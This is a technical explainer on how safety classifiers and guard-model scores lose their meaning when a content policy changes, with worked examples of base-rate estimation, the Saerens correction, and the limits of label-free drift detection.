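# Recalibrating safety classifiers when the definition of unacceptable content changes

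## What a safety score means and how a policy edit changes it

A safety classifier is a model that reads a piece of content and estimates whether it breaks a policy. Social platforms run these models on posts and videos. AI companies run them on chatbot prompts and responses, and usually call them guard models or guardrails. People label examples according to the written policy, developers train the classifier on those labels, and an operator decides how high a score must be before the system acts. Each step ties the classifier to one version of the policy.

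Policy text changes often. YouTube's public list of policy updates has dozens of dated entries since 2020. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, revises its rules for users every year. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) appeared on October 8, and the new rules took effect on November 12. A classifier trained before new rules take effect keeps producing scores afterward, and nothing in the scores shows that the rules have changed. Recalibration gives the scores a definite meaning again. This is difficult because an edit changes both how much of the traffic violates the policy and which items count as violations, and the two changes need different corrections.

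### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A safety score is usually a number between 0 and 1. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, which documents a free classifier for developers, describes the score as the model's confidence that an item belongs to a category such as harassment or violence. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores about 0.86 for violence and about 0.38 for graphic violence, and the classifier flags it for violence but not for graphic violence. A system normally flags an item when its score is above a set threshold. Developers can choose their own thresholds, but OpenAI warns that rules built on its scores may need recalibration over time because the company keeps upgrading the model. A policy edit creates the reverse problem, because the policy changes while the model stays the same.

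Many guard models are language models that simply answer "safe" or "unsafe". Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, a study of moderation under varying strictness, recover a score from the raw numbers z that the model computes for the two candidate words:

score = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

The score lies between 0 and 1, but it can be read as the probability of a violation only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that scores match frequencies: of the items with a score of 0.8, 80% are violations. Whether a classifier is calibrated depends on the traffic it scores and how that traffic is labeled. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, define calibration relative to a particular sample of data, and point out that one classifier cannot in general be calibrated for two samples with different rates of violations.

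The base rate, also called prevalence, is the share of traffic that violates the policy in force. It is often tiny. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) drew on 250,000 conversations from one week and put requests that broke the company's election rules at about 0.002%, which would be about five conversations in a sample of that size.

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of violating items that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of allowed items that it flags. The probability that a flagged item is a violation depends on both rates and on the base rate. Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and the base rate is 0.002%. In every 100,000 conversations, it would flag about 1,000, and fewer than two of those would be violations.

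A less extreme case, invented but with round numbers, is easier to follow through a policy edit. A platform's traffic falls into three groups. Group A is severe content, say explicit threats of violence. Group B is borderline, say wishes that somebody would come to harm. Group C is benign. The classifier sorts items into three score bands:

| Group | Share of traffic | High score | Medium score | Low score |
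|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, severe | 1% | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| B, borderline | 3% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| C, benign | 96% | 1% | 4% | 95% |

The system flags high scores only. The policy, for now, bans A and allows B and C.

Out of 100,000 items, 2,760 get a high score: 900 from A, 900 from B and 960 from C. The flag rate, meaning the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, is therefore 2.76%. The true positive rate is 90%. The false positive rate is 1,860 out of 99,000 allowed items, or 1.9%. And a high score means a 32.6% chance of a violation, by Bayes' rule:

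P(violating | high) = P(high | violating) × P(violating) / P(high) = 0.90 × 0.01 / 0.0276 = 0.326

An operator who has calibrated this classifier will have assigned 0.326 to the high band. The formula shows that this number depends on how violating items score, how common they are, and how often items of any kind score high.

### Three ways the data can change

Write X for an item as the classifier sees it and Y for its correct label, violating or allowed. The joint distribution P(X,Y) records how often each combination of item and label turns up, and it splits into two factors in two equally valid ways:

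P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X,Y) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

The first line begins with the traffic. P(X) is the mix of content that arrives, and P(Y|X) is the chance that a given item is a violation. This is where the labeling rule enters, the function that assigns "violating" or "allowed" to each item under a given policy. The second line begins with the labels. P(Y) is the base rate, and P(X|Y) describes what violating items look like and what allowed items look like. González and colleagues classify changes in data by asking which of these four terms stay fixed, and in the vocabulary of content moderation their scheme comes to this:

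| Change | Mix of content, P(X) | Base rate, P(Y) | Look of each class, P(X given Y) | Label given the item, P(Y given X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate shift | changes | changes | fixed | changes |
| Traffic shift | changes | may change | changes | fixed |
| Rule change | fixed | usually changes | changes | changes |

In a base-rate shift, violations become more or less common, but violating items look the same as before, and so do allowed items. A wave of threats after a football match is a base-rate shift if the threats read like earlier ones. The last cell of that row is correct even though nobody has redefined a threat, because a classifier never has quite enough information to be certain, and an ambiguous message is more likely to be a threat when threats are more common.

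A traffic shift is a change in the mix of content while the correct label of each item stays the same. In October 2026, for example, questions about elections or voting made up about 0.51% of conversations, and Anthropic expected the share of political and election-related queries to grow as Election Day approached. That growth would not change whether any particular question is a violation.

Even so, a traffic shift can make a coarse score unreliable. Suppose that borderline content on the invented platform doubles from 3% of traffic to 6%, replacing benign content, while the policy and every item's label stay the same. The high band now contains twice as many borderline items as before, and the violating share in it drops from 32.6% to 24.8%. In the table, the X in the fixed P(Y|X) is everything the classifier can see about an item, and a three-band score discards most of that information.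 González and colleagues describe a related case in marine biology, where researchers count plankton by broad class and an increase in one species changes what its class looks like. If the researchers had counted by species, they would have seen a simple base-rate shift.

A rule change gives the same item a different correct label. González and colleagues give an example that closely fits moderation, in which each class contains two clusters and one cluster switches classes. They call this concept shift and rate it the hardest of the three kinds of shift because the change happens outside the data, and a model can follow it only if someone supplies the new relation between items and labels, for instance through newly labeled examples.

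In the literature, base-rate shift is called "label shift" or "prior probability shift", and traffic shift is called "covariate shift". The name "label shift" is misleading because the labels themselves don't change. In *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) call rule change "real drift" and contrast it with "virtual drift", a change in P(X). They add that methods working without labels have only virtual drift to consider, which is a problem for anyone trying to detect a policy edit from unlabelled traffic.

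Posts that arrive just after a policy edit takes effect resemble those that arrived just before, so P(X) stays the same. Suppose the new policy on the invented platform bans B as well as A. P(Y|X) flips from "allowed" to "violating" for every borderline item. P(X|Y) changes for both classes. Violating content used to be all A and is now one quarter A and three quarters B, while allowed content no longer includes the borderline items. P(Y) rises from 1% to 4%. Policy edits usually change P(Y), but an edit that bans one kind of content and permits another of equal volume leaves it the same while still relabeling a good deal of content.

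Even if traffic is the same just after a policy edit takes effect, it may change over the next month as people read the new policy, or run into it, and adjust. González and colleagues mention that traffic changed after Twitter raised its length limit from 140 characters to 280 in 2017, with longer tweets becoming more common among both positive and negative opinions. That rule concerned format, whereas a new ban would more likely push people to reword their posts or post elsewhere. If a company announces the edit in advance, as Anthropic did by five weeks, some people may start before the effective date. The traffic shift therefore tends to follow the rule change or overlap with it, so a comparison of March with June mixes the effects of both.

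Published figures also mix the effects of rule changes with changes in what people upload. YouTube estimates its violative view rate by sending a sample of videos to human reviewers. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* says the rate may rise temporarily after a policy update, as the company's systems ramp up to catch newly banned material. Readers who attribute that rise to worse behavior by uploaders would be mistaking a rule change for a base-rate shift.

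### Four kinds of policy edit

A policy edit changes the correct label of some content, called the reclassified content. Where this content lies differs between edits and determines how much of the old classifier remains useful.

**Some policy edits move a severity cut-off.** In February 2026 YouTube began to let videos showing 30-round gun magazines earn advertising revenue, up from a limit of 29 rounds. Only the number changed, so the reclassified videos are all just past the old limit. The invented platform's edit is of the same kind, but it reclassifies content across a wider range of severity.

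Some classifiers are designed for this kind of edit and give the strip its own label. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a guard model from Alibaba with three outputs: safe, controversial and unsafe. A strict mode counts controversial items as unsafe, and a loose mode counts them as safe. Which mode scores better depends on the benchmark. On prompts from ToxicChat, the largest version reached an F1 score of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. (F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, and precision is the share of flagged items that are violations.) On Aegis, it scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The model's three-way verdicts were the same in both modes, and the scores differed because one way of counting controversial items matched each benchmark's labels better.

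Ding and colleagues built a benchmark, FlexBench, to test classifiers under different definitions of unsafe content. It holds 4,000 prompts and responses that human annotators sorted into five tiers of severity. A strict regime treats only the benign tier as safe, a moderate regime also allows the low tier, and a loose regime allows the next tier up as well. Half the items are benign and the other four tiers are equal in size, so the same set of items contains 50% violations under the strict regime, 37.5% under the moderate one and 25% under the loose one. On prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 fell from 83.0 under the strict regime to 67.1 under the loose one, although the researchers had chosen a separate threshold for each. Some of this fall is expected, because F1 tends to drop as violations get rarer. But rarity can't explain all of it, because on responses the same model did worst under the strict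 regime, where violations were most common.

When a policy adds a category, the newly banned items can lie anywhere in an existing classifier's score range. On October 20, 2025, for example, YouTube started to remove videos that falsely claim tobacco or nicotine is not addictive or harmful. A classifier trained earlier would not have been trained to give a high score to a cheerful video about harmless nicotine. Many of the newly banned videos will probably score at the bottom, among millions of innocuous ones, and lowering the threshold enough to catch them would also flag much of the innocuous material.

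**Removing a category.** According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, the Anthropic policy that took effect on November 12 ended a blanket ban on personalized vote targeting by campaigns and removed journalism from the list of high-risk uses. Vote-targeting requests that an older classifier correctly scored high may now be false positives. But it can be hard to tell from a summary whether an edit loosened or tightened a rule. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects*, lists election targeting among the areas where the same update tightened the rules. The two accounts can both be true if the new policy allows some requests that were banned and bans others that were allowed, in which case the net change in the base rate hides how many requests moved in each direction.

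**Adding an exemption.** The sexual-content category in OpenAI's guide excludes sex education and wellness. Goa reports that Anthropic's new ban on sustained cruelty toward its models exempts ordinary frustration, dark creative themes and research. Exempt items share vocabulary and imagery with forbidden ones, so a classifier that never learned the exemption will tend to give them high scores, mixed in with those of real violations, and no threshold will separate the two. A policy edit can also narrow or remove an exemption. In 2021 YouTube stopped accepting educational, documentary, scientific or artistic context as a reason to keep up footage of violent sexual assault, and in July 2022 it began to require more such context for footage of animal abuse.

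The SingGuard Team at Ant Group, which built a guard model for text and images, used a similar list to create training data (*SingGuard*, 2026). They broadened or narrowed existing rules, added exemptions, changed what evidence or intent a rule requires, and altered which rule takes priority, then relabeled the same sample under each edited text. A sample can stay safe, stay unsafe, change from safe to unsafe, or change from unsafe to safe. Only the last two outcomes are reclassified content. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests image classifiers in a similar way, using the same picture with different rules that call for different decisions. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes experts relabeling a fixed set of items to count how many labels change before anyone modifies the classifier.

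Many edits produce no crossings. Anthropic presents most of its 2026 changes as clarifications, and its new section on deceptive campaigns gathers prohibitions that were scattered through the old text. In November 2023 YouTube announced that text and picture posts it had always removed could now also earn the channel a strike, which changed the penalty but not the label. In principle, the old scores keep their meaning after such an edit, but reviewers who work from a clearer text may start to label differently.

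### The same scores after the edit

On the invented platform the crossings all run one way, from allowed to violating, and they comprise the whole of group B. Counting violations in each score band before and after gives the calibration table for the edit:

| Score band | Items per 100,000 | Violations, old policy | Share violating, old | Violations, new policy | Share violating, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
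| High | 2,760 | 900 | 32.6% | 1,800 | 65.2% |
| Medium | 5,420 | 80 | 1.5% | 1,580 | 29.2% |
| Low | 91,820 | 20 | 0.02% | 620 | 0.68% |

The policy edit changes no scores, so the second column is the same before and after it, and the flag rate stays at 2.76%. But the meaning of a score changes in every band, because the violating share doubles in the high band and grows about twentyfold in the medium band and thirtyfold in the low band.

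Some of the usual measures now look better. A flagged item is twice as likely to be a violation, and the false positive rate falls from 1.9% to 1.0%, because 900 flagged borderline items now count as violations. But the true positive rate drops from 90% to 45%. The classifier used to miss 100 violations in every 100,000 items and now misses 2,200, most of them in the medium band, which the system does not flag.

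A standard summary of calibration understates the damage. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) measures guard models by expected calibration error, which is the gap between average confidence and observed accuracy in each score band, weighted by the band's share of items and summed. If the operator had calibrated the bands perfectly under the old policy, the edit raises this error from zero to only 3 percentage points, even though missed violations rise twenty-two-fold. The error equals group B's share of traffic because every reclassified item moved in the same direction and adds its own weight to the gap in its band.

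The edit raised the base rate from 1% to 4%, but its effects differ from those of an equal base-rate shift under the old policy. Suppose the old policy had stayed in force and severe content had grown to 4% of traffic, with B and C shrinking in proportion. The high band would then be 66.6% violations, close to the 65.2% after the edit, but the medium band would be 5.8% violations instead of 29.2%, and the flag rate would rise to 5.4% instead of staying at 2.76%. The results differ because the edit changes how violations are distributed across the score bands. When severe content grows, 90% of violations still score high, 8% medium and 2% low. After the edit, those shares are 45%, 39.5% and 15.5%, a change that a correction based only on the new base rate would miss.

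## Estimating and correcting a change in how common violations are

The base rate of violations keeps changing between policy edits. A spam campaign or a wave of threats after a news event may double it within a day. The operator then needs to know what share of traffic violates the policy and how likely content with a score of 0.50 is to be a violation. They can estimate both from unlabeled traffic if the change is a pure base-rate shift, in which the content within each class looks the same as before. The same methods apply after a policy edit, once someone has measured the classifier's error rates under the new rule.

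### From the flag rate to the base rate

The simplest estimate of the base rate is the flag rate, and it is a poor one. The classifier on the invented platform flags 2.76% of traffic when only 1% violates the policy, because most of its flags fall on allowed items. It catches violating items at its true positive rate (TPR) and flags allowed items at its false positive rate (FPR), so

flag rate = TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate)

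Solving for the base rate gives the adjusted count:

base rate = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The two error rates come from old labeled examples and the flag rate comes from new traffic, so no new labeling is needed. González and colleagues explain why the old error rates still hold in a base-rate shift. The classifier has not changed, so if violating items look the same as before, the same share of them will score high.

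Suppose severe content on the platform doubles from 1% to 2% of traffic while the borderline and benign groups shrink in proportion. The TPR is 90% and the FPR 1.88%, so the flag rate rises to 3.64%. An operator who watched only the flag rate would see it grow by about a third. The adjusted count recovers the doubling:

(0.0364 − 0.0188) / (0.900 − 0.0188) = 0.020

Most policies have more than two labels, since an item can be harassment, fraud, graphic violence or nothing at all. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, gave the adjusted count a matrix form that handles any number of classes, and called it black-box shift estimation. It starts from a confusion matrix C, which records how often each predicted label occurred together with each correct label in the old data. For every class there is an unknown weight w, its new share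 of traffic divided by its old share. If μ lists the share of new traffic that receives each predicted label, then

μ = C w, and therefore w = C⁻¹ μ

With only two classes this comes to a pair of equations. On the invented platform they are

0.0364 = 0.0090 × w(violating) + 0.0186 × w(allowed)

0.9636 = 0.0010 × w(violating) + 0.9714 × w(allowed)

The solution is 2.00 for violating items and 0.99 for allowed ones, so violations have doubled and everything else has shrunk by 1%.

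The classifier can be inaccurate, biased or badly calibrated, because the confusion matrix records its mistakes. The matrix only has to be invertible, which for two classes means that the TPR and FPR differ. Every class in the new traffic must also appear in the old labeled data, so someone must first label examples of any newly banned category. When these conditions hold and the content within each class looks the same as before, Lipton and colleagues prove that the class shares have changed if and only if the distribution of predicted labels has changed. An operator can therefore test for a base-rate shift by comparing flag rates from two periods.

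### From an old score to a new one

Once the new base rate is known, Bayes' rule gives the new meaning of every score. The odds that an item is a violation are the odds for traffic in general multiplied by a factor for the item's appearance, namely how much more often violating items look like this than allowed items do. A base-rate shift leaves the second factor alone. If s is a calibrated score, p the old base rate and q the new one, the corrected score is

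new score = s × (q/p) / [s × (q/p) + (1 − s) × (1 − q)/(1 − p)]

When the base rate rises from 1% to 2%, every item's odds of being a violation increase by a factor of 2.02. A score of 0.10 becomes 0.18, a score of 0.50 becomes 0.67, and a score of 0.90 becomes 0.95. On the invented platform, the violation rate rises from 32.6% to 49.4% in the high band and from 1.5% to 2.9% in the medium band.

The correction never changes the order of items, so an operator can flag the same items by moving the threshold instead. To flag items with at least an even chance of being violations, the operator can either apply the formula and flag at 0.50 or leave the scores alone and flag at 0.33.

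### The Saerens method

Correct scores depend on the base rate, and the base rate is the average of the correct scores. In 2002 Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, broke this circle with expectation-maximization, a general technique that alternates between filling in missing information and re-estimating a quantity from the filled-in data. Here the correct labels of the new items are missing. The procedure has four steps:

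1. Set the estimate q to the old base rate.
2. Correct the score of every new item with the formula above, using the current q.
3. Average the corrected scores and make the result the new q.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until q stops moving.

After severe content doubles, the platform starts at q = 1%, so the first pass changes no scores. Their average over the new traffic is 1.29%, because more items now fall in the high band. Setting q to 1.29% raises the high band's score from 32.6% to 38.5% and the average to 1.53%. A third pass raises them to 42.7% and 1.71%. The estimate settles at 2%, where the high band's score is 49.4%. Each pass makes the observed mix of scores more probable, until no other base rate would make it more probable.

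Saerens and colleagues compared their method with the confusion-matrix approach on synthetic data. They trained a neural network on equal numbers of two classes, then applied it to test sets in which one class's share ranged from 10% to 90%. When the true share was 10%, their method's average estimate was 14.7%, and the confusion matrix's was 18.1%. Both estimates were biased toward the 50% share in the training data, which would be a serious problem where the true share is 1%. Correcting the scores still raised the network's accuracy on the 10% test sets from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% it reached when the true share was used for the correction.

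On test sets whose class shares had not changed, the correction lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend running a likelihood-ratio test before correcting. The test calculates how many times more likely the scores are under the new base rate than under the old one, then compares twice the logarithm of that ratio with a chi-square distribution. In their experiment, the test detected a change in all ten runs at every shifted share, and in none of the runs where the share had stayed at 50%.

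### Why the scores must be calibrated

The adjusted count uses only the number of flags, but the Saerens method averages scores as if they were probabilities. Suppose the scores on the invented platform ran a little high and averaged 1.5% on old traffic, where 1% of items were violations. If nothing changed, the first average would still be 1.5%. The second pass would then adjust for an increase from 1% to 1.5%, pushing all the scores up further, and the method would end up estimating a large increase in violations when there had been none.

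Neural networks are often overconfident, and the usual repair is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw output by a constant before turning it into a probability. With two classes, this makes scores more or less extreme but leaves 0.50 where it was, so it cannot fix scores that run too high or too low overall. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, added a separate constant for each class. For a two-class problem, their bias-corrected version is the same as Platt scaling, an older method that fits two numbers a and b to labeled examples:

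calibrated score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × raw output + b)))

The number a stretches or compresses the scores, and b moves them all up or down.

Saerens and colleagues set the old base rate p to the share of positive labels in the training data. Alexandari and colleagues recommend using the average calibrated score on old data instead. They prove that, when traffic has not changed, the method returns the base rate it started from only if p equals this average. With this choice, any bias left in the scores appears in both p and the new average, so unchanged traffic gives an unchanged estimate. They also prove that the likelihood has no false peaks where the procedure could get stuck, a risk that Saerens and colleagues had raised.

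With these changes the Saerens method did better than black-box shift estimation on handwritten digits, everyday photographs and retinal scans. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, attribute this to black-box shift estimation's use of a confusion matrix, which counts all flagged items the same, whether they scored 0.71 or 0.99, and so loses information that a calibrated score keeps. In their tests the mean squared error of the Saerens method was between a tenth and half that of black-box shift estimation. They also show that the Saerens estimate converges on the true value as data accumulates if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix is invertible. In their example of a miscalibrated classifier, the error is proportional to both the miscalibration and the size of the shift, so poor calibration does the most harm when the shift is large.

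### How accurate the estimates are

González and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these methods, on Amazon reviews of books and electronics. They counted reviews with more than three stars as positive and those with fewer than three as negative. They trained simple word-based classifiers on sets of 5,000 reviews, with positive shares from 2% to 98%. They then drew test samples of 500 reviews with positive shares from 0% to 100%, choosing at random within each class so that only the positive share changed. They tested each method on 60,500 of these samples. The mean errors below are in percentage points, and a range covers the two directions of shift.

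| Difference in base rate | Naive counting | Adjusted count | Saerens method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 points | 4.7–4.8 | 3.2–3.4 | 1.5–1.7 |
| 30 points | 9.1–9.2 | 5.5–6.3 | 2.0 |
| 50 points | 16.6–16.7 | 8.6–8.9 | 2.4–2.9 |
| 70 points | 27.1–27.2 | 9.5–9.9 | 2.7–4.1 |
| 90 points | 47.8–47.9 | 4.9–5.2 | 2.9–4.1 |

Naive counting, which takes the flag rate as the base rate, is very inaccurate when the shift is large, while the average error of the Saerens method stays below five points at every degree of shift. The top row is more relevant to moderation than the bottom row because a base rate seldom moves by 50 points. Even in the top row, the average error of 1.4 points is larger than the invented platform's entire base rate. An operator with millions of items would have much less random error than these small samples of 500. But apart from samples with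 no positives, the lowest share of positives González and colleagues tested was 10%, so their results provide little evidence about traffic in which 1% of items are violations.

### When only part of a class grows

The random sampling in that experiment guaranteed that the content within each class would look the same as before, but in real traffic it can change. In the earlier traffic shift on the invented platform, only borderline content doubles, from 3% to 6%, and the old policy still allows it. The classifier then flags 900 severe, 1,800 borderline and 930 benign items in every 100,000. The flag rate is 3.63%, almost the same as the 3.64% that followed a real doubling of violations, so the adjusted count again gives 2.0%, even though the true base rate is still 1%.

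The Saerens method does no better, settling at 2.1%. The likelihood-ratio test doesn't help either, because its result is significant whether violations double or only borderline content does. With 100,000 items, any value above 6.6 is significant at the 1% level, and the test gives about 265 in the first case and about 300 in the second. An operator who trusted these figures would raise the high band's score from 32.6% to about 50%. The true share of violations in that band has fallen to 24.8%, so it would have been better to leave the scores alone.

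González and colleagues produced the same kind of failure with their reviews. They trained classifiers on data in which two thirds of the positive reviews were about books, then varied the base rate by adding or removing only positive book reviews. The methods that correct for a base-rate shift got worse, while naive counting happened to improve because the classifiers recognized positive book reviews more easily than positive electronics reviews, which partly offset its usual error. They conclude that a correction can do harm when the examples within a class change, and that no general method can identify which kind of shift has occurred.

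An operator can still catch some failures by repeating the adjusted count at a second threshold. If the platform flagged medium scores as well as high ones, the TPR would be 98% and the FPR 7.3%. After a real doubling of violations, this second count also gives 2.0%. After the growth in borderline content, it gives 3.5%, which differs from the first count and so shows that something other than the base rate has changed. Matching counts are weaker evidence that only the base rate has changed, because a change in the content's appearance could affect both thresholds in the same way.

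A more thorough remedy is to estimate how common each group within a class is. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* describes an algorithm that divides each class into hidden subclasses and assumes that only the subclasses' shares change. The invented platform could estimate the groups' shares directly if its old labels distinguished severe, borderline and benign content. With three groups and three score bands, it would have three equations to solve for the new traffic, and these give the correct shares of 1%, 6% and 93%. This method works only for groups that have been labeled and that the classifier scores differently.

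### Choosing what to hold fixed

All the corrections so far hold fixed how each class scores, P(score|Y), known as the class-conditional densities. The alternative is to hold fixed the calibration curve, P(Y|score), so that a score of 0.50 means the same this month as last month. The new base rate is then simply the average of the old calibrated scores over the new traffic. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, treat this choice as the central decision in estimating a base rate. On the invented platform the two assumptions give these results:

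| What happened | True base rate | Class-conditional densities fixed | Calibration curve fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe content doubled | 2% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Borderline content doubled | 1% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

Neither assumption tells the two events apart. A fixed calibration curve is wrong both times, though in the second case it comes closer.

Wu and Resnick connect the choice of assumption to how labels arise. When someone decides to recommend a product and then writes a review to match, the label shapes the text, so the class-conditional densities should be stable. A toxicity label instead depends on how readers react to a comment that already exists, which favors a stable calibration curve. Moderation under a written policy fits this second case because a reviewer reads an item and then applies the rule. But Wu and Resnick point out that the curve can move even when every item keeps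 its label, as it did in the high band when borderline content doubled.

In their simulations, a better classifier reduced the error from wrongly assuming a fixed calibration curve. In one pair, the true share of violations rose from 20% to 60% while the class-conditional densities stayed fixed. Assuming a fixed curve gave an estimate of 52.6% with a strong classifier but 23.9% with a weak one. The opposite mistake can be worse. When the curve was stable and the true share was 33.4%, assuming fixed densities with a weak classifier gave an estimate of 98.0%. Assuming fixed densities exaggerates any change in the scores and can push an estimate to 0% or 100%. Assuming a fixed calibration curve understates change, and the estimate always stays within the curve's range. On the invented platform, it could not exceed 32.6% even if every item were a violation.

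Wu and Resnick then estimated how many comments on news stories were toxic in each week of 2022. They scored comments with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, and paid crowdworkers to label about 1,150 comments from each platform, all from August 2021. Their estimates were 7.75% for Reddit, 9.39% for Twitter/X and 12.93% for YouTube. The two assumptions produced series that differed by much more than the sampling error. Toward the end of the year, the estimates for Twitter/X were lower than those for Reddit with fixed densities and higher with a fixed curve.

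In May 2022 Perspective API changed and began giving many comments much lower scores, which gave Wu and Resnick some evidence about which assumption to prefer. They scored their labeled comments again and fitted a second calibration curve. Estimated toxicity still dropped sharply at the changeover when they assumed fixed densities, but hardly moved when they assumed a fixed curve. Comments are unlikely to have become less toxic in the same week that the classifier changed, so the fixed curve looks more credible for this task. An operator can make the same comparison by running two classifiers on the same traffic and preferring the assumption under which their estimates agree.

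### When violations are very rare

All these methods become less reliable as the base rate approaches zero, because flags on allowed items far outnumber flags on violations. At a base rate of 2%, an error in the FPR moves the adjusted count 49 times as far as an equal error in the TPR. Suppose the invented platform measures both rates on 10,000 randomly chosen items, of which about 100 are violations. Even with unlimited new traffic, its estimate of a true base rate of 2% could range from about 1.7% to 2.3%, which is precise enough to detect a doubling from 1%.

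The classifier in the election example had a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, on traffic where 0.002% of conversations broke the rules. Its flag rate would be 1.0018%. If the operator had measured the FPR as 0.99% instead of 1.00%, the adjusted count would estimate the violation rate at 0.013%, more than six times the true rate. If the operator had measured it as 1.01%, the estimate would be negative. Even to reduce the standard error of the FPR to 0.01 percentage points, the operator would need about a million labeled allowed items.

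Theory also suggests larger errors when one class is rare. Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error that grows with the inverse square of a number that, for a perfect classifier, equals the share of the rarest class. Going from a share of 1% to 0.002% multiplies that factor by 250,000. González and colleagues found that the adjusted count sometimes made very large errors even when positives were 2% or 98% of the training data. In 46 of the 100 worst cases, the gap between TPR and FPR was below 0.05, so the formula divided by a number close to zero.

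Several newer estimators try to handle this uncertainty better. Ziegler and Czyż (2023), in *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators*, treat the base rate and the error rates as unknowns with probability distributions. This gives a range of plausible base rates that never goes below zero and stays wide when there are too few labels. Kimura (2025), in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, shares information between similar classes, which steadies the estimates for rare categories. For example, if a guard model has few examples of one kind of fraud, the estimate for that kind could also use the model's record on other kinds. When the only classes are "violating" and "allowed", there is little information to share.

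*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) replaces the repeated averaging of the Saerens method with a single pass through the items, from the most confident to the least. The method first counts the labels of items about which the classifier is nearly certain. It then uses the running count to correct the prediction for each remaining item, and adds that item's most probable label to the count. This requires only that the top label be right, which is a weaker requirement than full calibration. The method beat the Saerens method on two standard image collections, but it could fail completely when violations are rare. On the invented platform, no score band reaches a 50% probability of violation, so "allowed" is always the most probable label and the method would estimate a base rate of zero.

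Kimura, like Zhang and colleagues, still assumes that each class looks the same as before, so growth in borderline content would make both estimators inaccurate too.

When violations are rare, choosing better conversations to label helps more than using a better formula. Wu and Resnick advise oversampling score ranges that are rare in the traffic. At a base rate of 0.002%, reviewers would have to read about five million random conversations to find 100 violations, but only about 56,000 flagged ones. Oversampling distorts each class's score distribution in the labeled sample, so Wu and Resnick first fit the calibration curve, then combine it with the scores of all the traffic to calculate the class-conditional densities.

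## Why unlabeled traffic cannot reveal a changed rule

When violations become more common, more items score high, and an operator can estimate the new base rate from the flag rate. A policy edit does not immediately change the traffic or its scores, so they cannot reveal that the rule has changed.

### The day of the edit

On the day the invented platform bans borderline content, the flag rate is still 2.76%, and the operator still has the old error rates, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1.88%. The adjusted count gives

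(0.0276 − 0.0188) / (0.900 − 0.0188) = 0.010

The true base rate is now 4%. The formula itself still works, but both error rates belong to the old policy. With the new ones, a recall of 45% and an FPR of 1.0%, the result is correct:

(0.0276 − 0.010) / (0.45 − 0.010) = 0.040

The operator cannot calculate the new error rates without knowing which items now violate the policy.

The other methods fail in the same way, so an operator who ran all these checks would conclude that nothing had happened. The Saerens method starts at 1% and stops there because the scores still average 1%. The likelihood-ratio test then compares two identical base rates and gives zero. Repeating the adjusted count at a second threshold exposed the growth in borderline content, but here it gives 1.0% again.

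### Why no other statistic does better

Solozobov (2026) gives a general argument in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*. Anything a monitor computes without labels, such as the flag rate, the average score or the share of posts that contain a certain word, depends only on the items. If the mix of items stays the same, every such quantity keeps the same distribution, even if the labels change. An alarm that goes off by chance in 5% of ordinary weeks therefore has a 5% chance of going off in the week the rule changes. Collecting more traffic doesn't help, because it only makes the estimates of these unchanged distributions more precise.

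Solozobov suggests watching for disagreement between several models as a partial remedy. But disagreement between fixed models also depends only on the items, so it will not change on the day of an edit unless someone has retrained one of the models on new labels.

On the invented platform, very different rules fit the same traffic:

| Content banned | Flag rate | Base rate | Recall | Flagged items that violate |
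|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe only | 2.76% | 1% | 90% | 32.6% |
| Severe and borderline | 2.76% | 4% | 45% | 65.2% |
| Borderline only | 2.76% | 3% | 30% | 32.6% |

Nobody would write the third policy, but nothing in the unlabeled data rules it out.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that perfect knowledge of both the old labeled data and the new unlabeled traffic is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new traffic. The operator also needs an assumption that leaves only one possible P(Y|X).

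The proof starts with two labeling rules that both fit what the operator knows. Where the rules differ, it constructs a classifier that labels an item "allowed" if a violation is more likely under the first rule than under the second, and "violating" if a violation is less likely. This classifier makes more errors under the first rule than under the second. But the operator's data are the same under both rules, so any method of estimating accuracy must return the same number for both and be wrong for at least one. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard in general as learning the new rule. On the platform, 1.96% of the classifier's decisions are wrong under the old policy and 3.16% under the new one.

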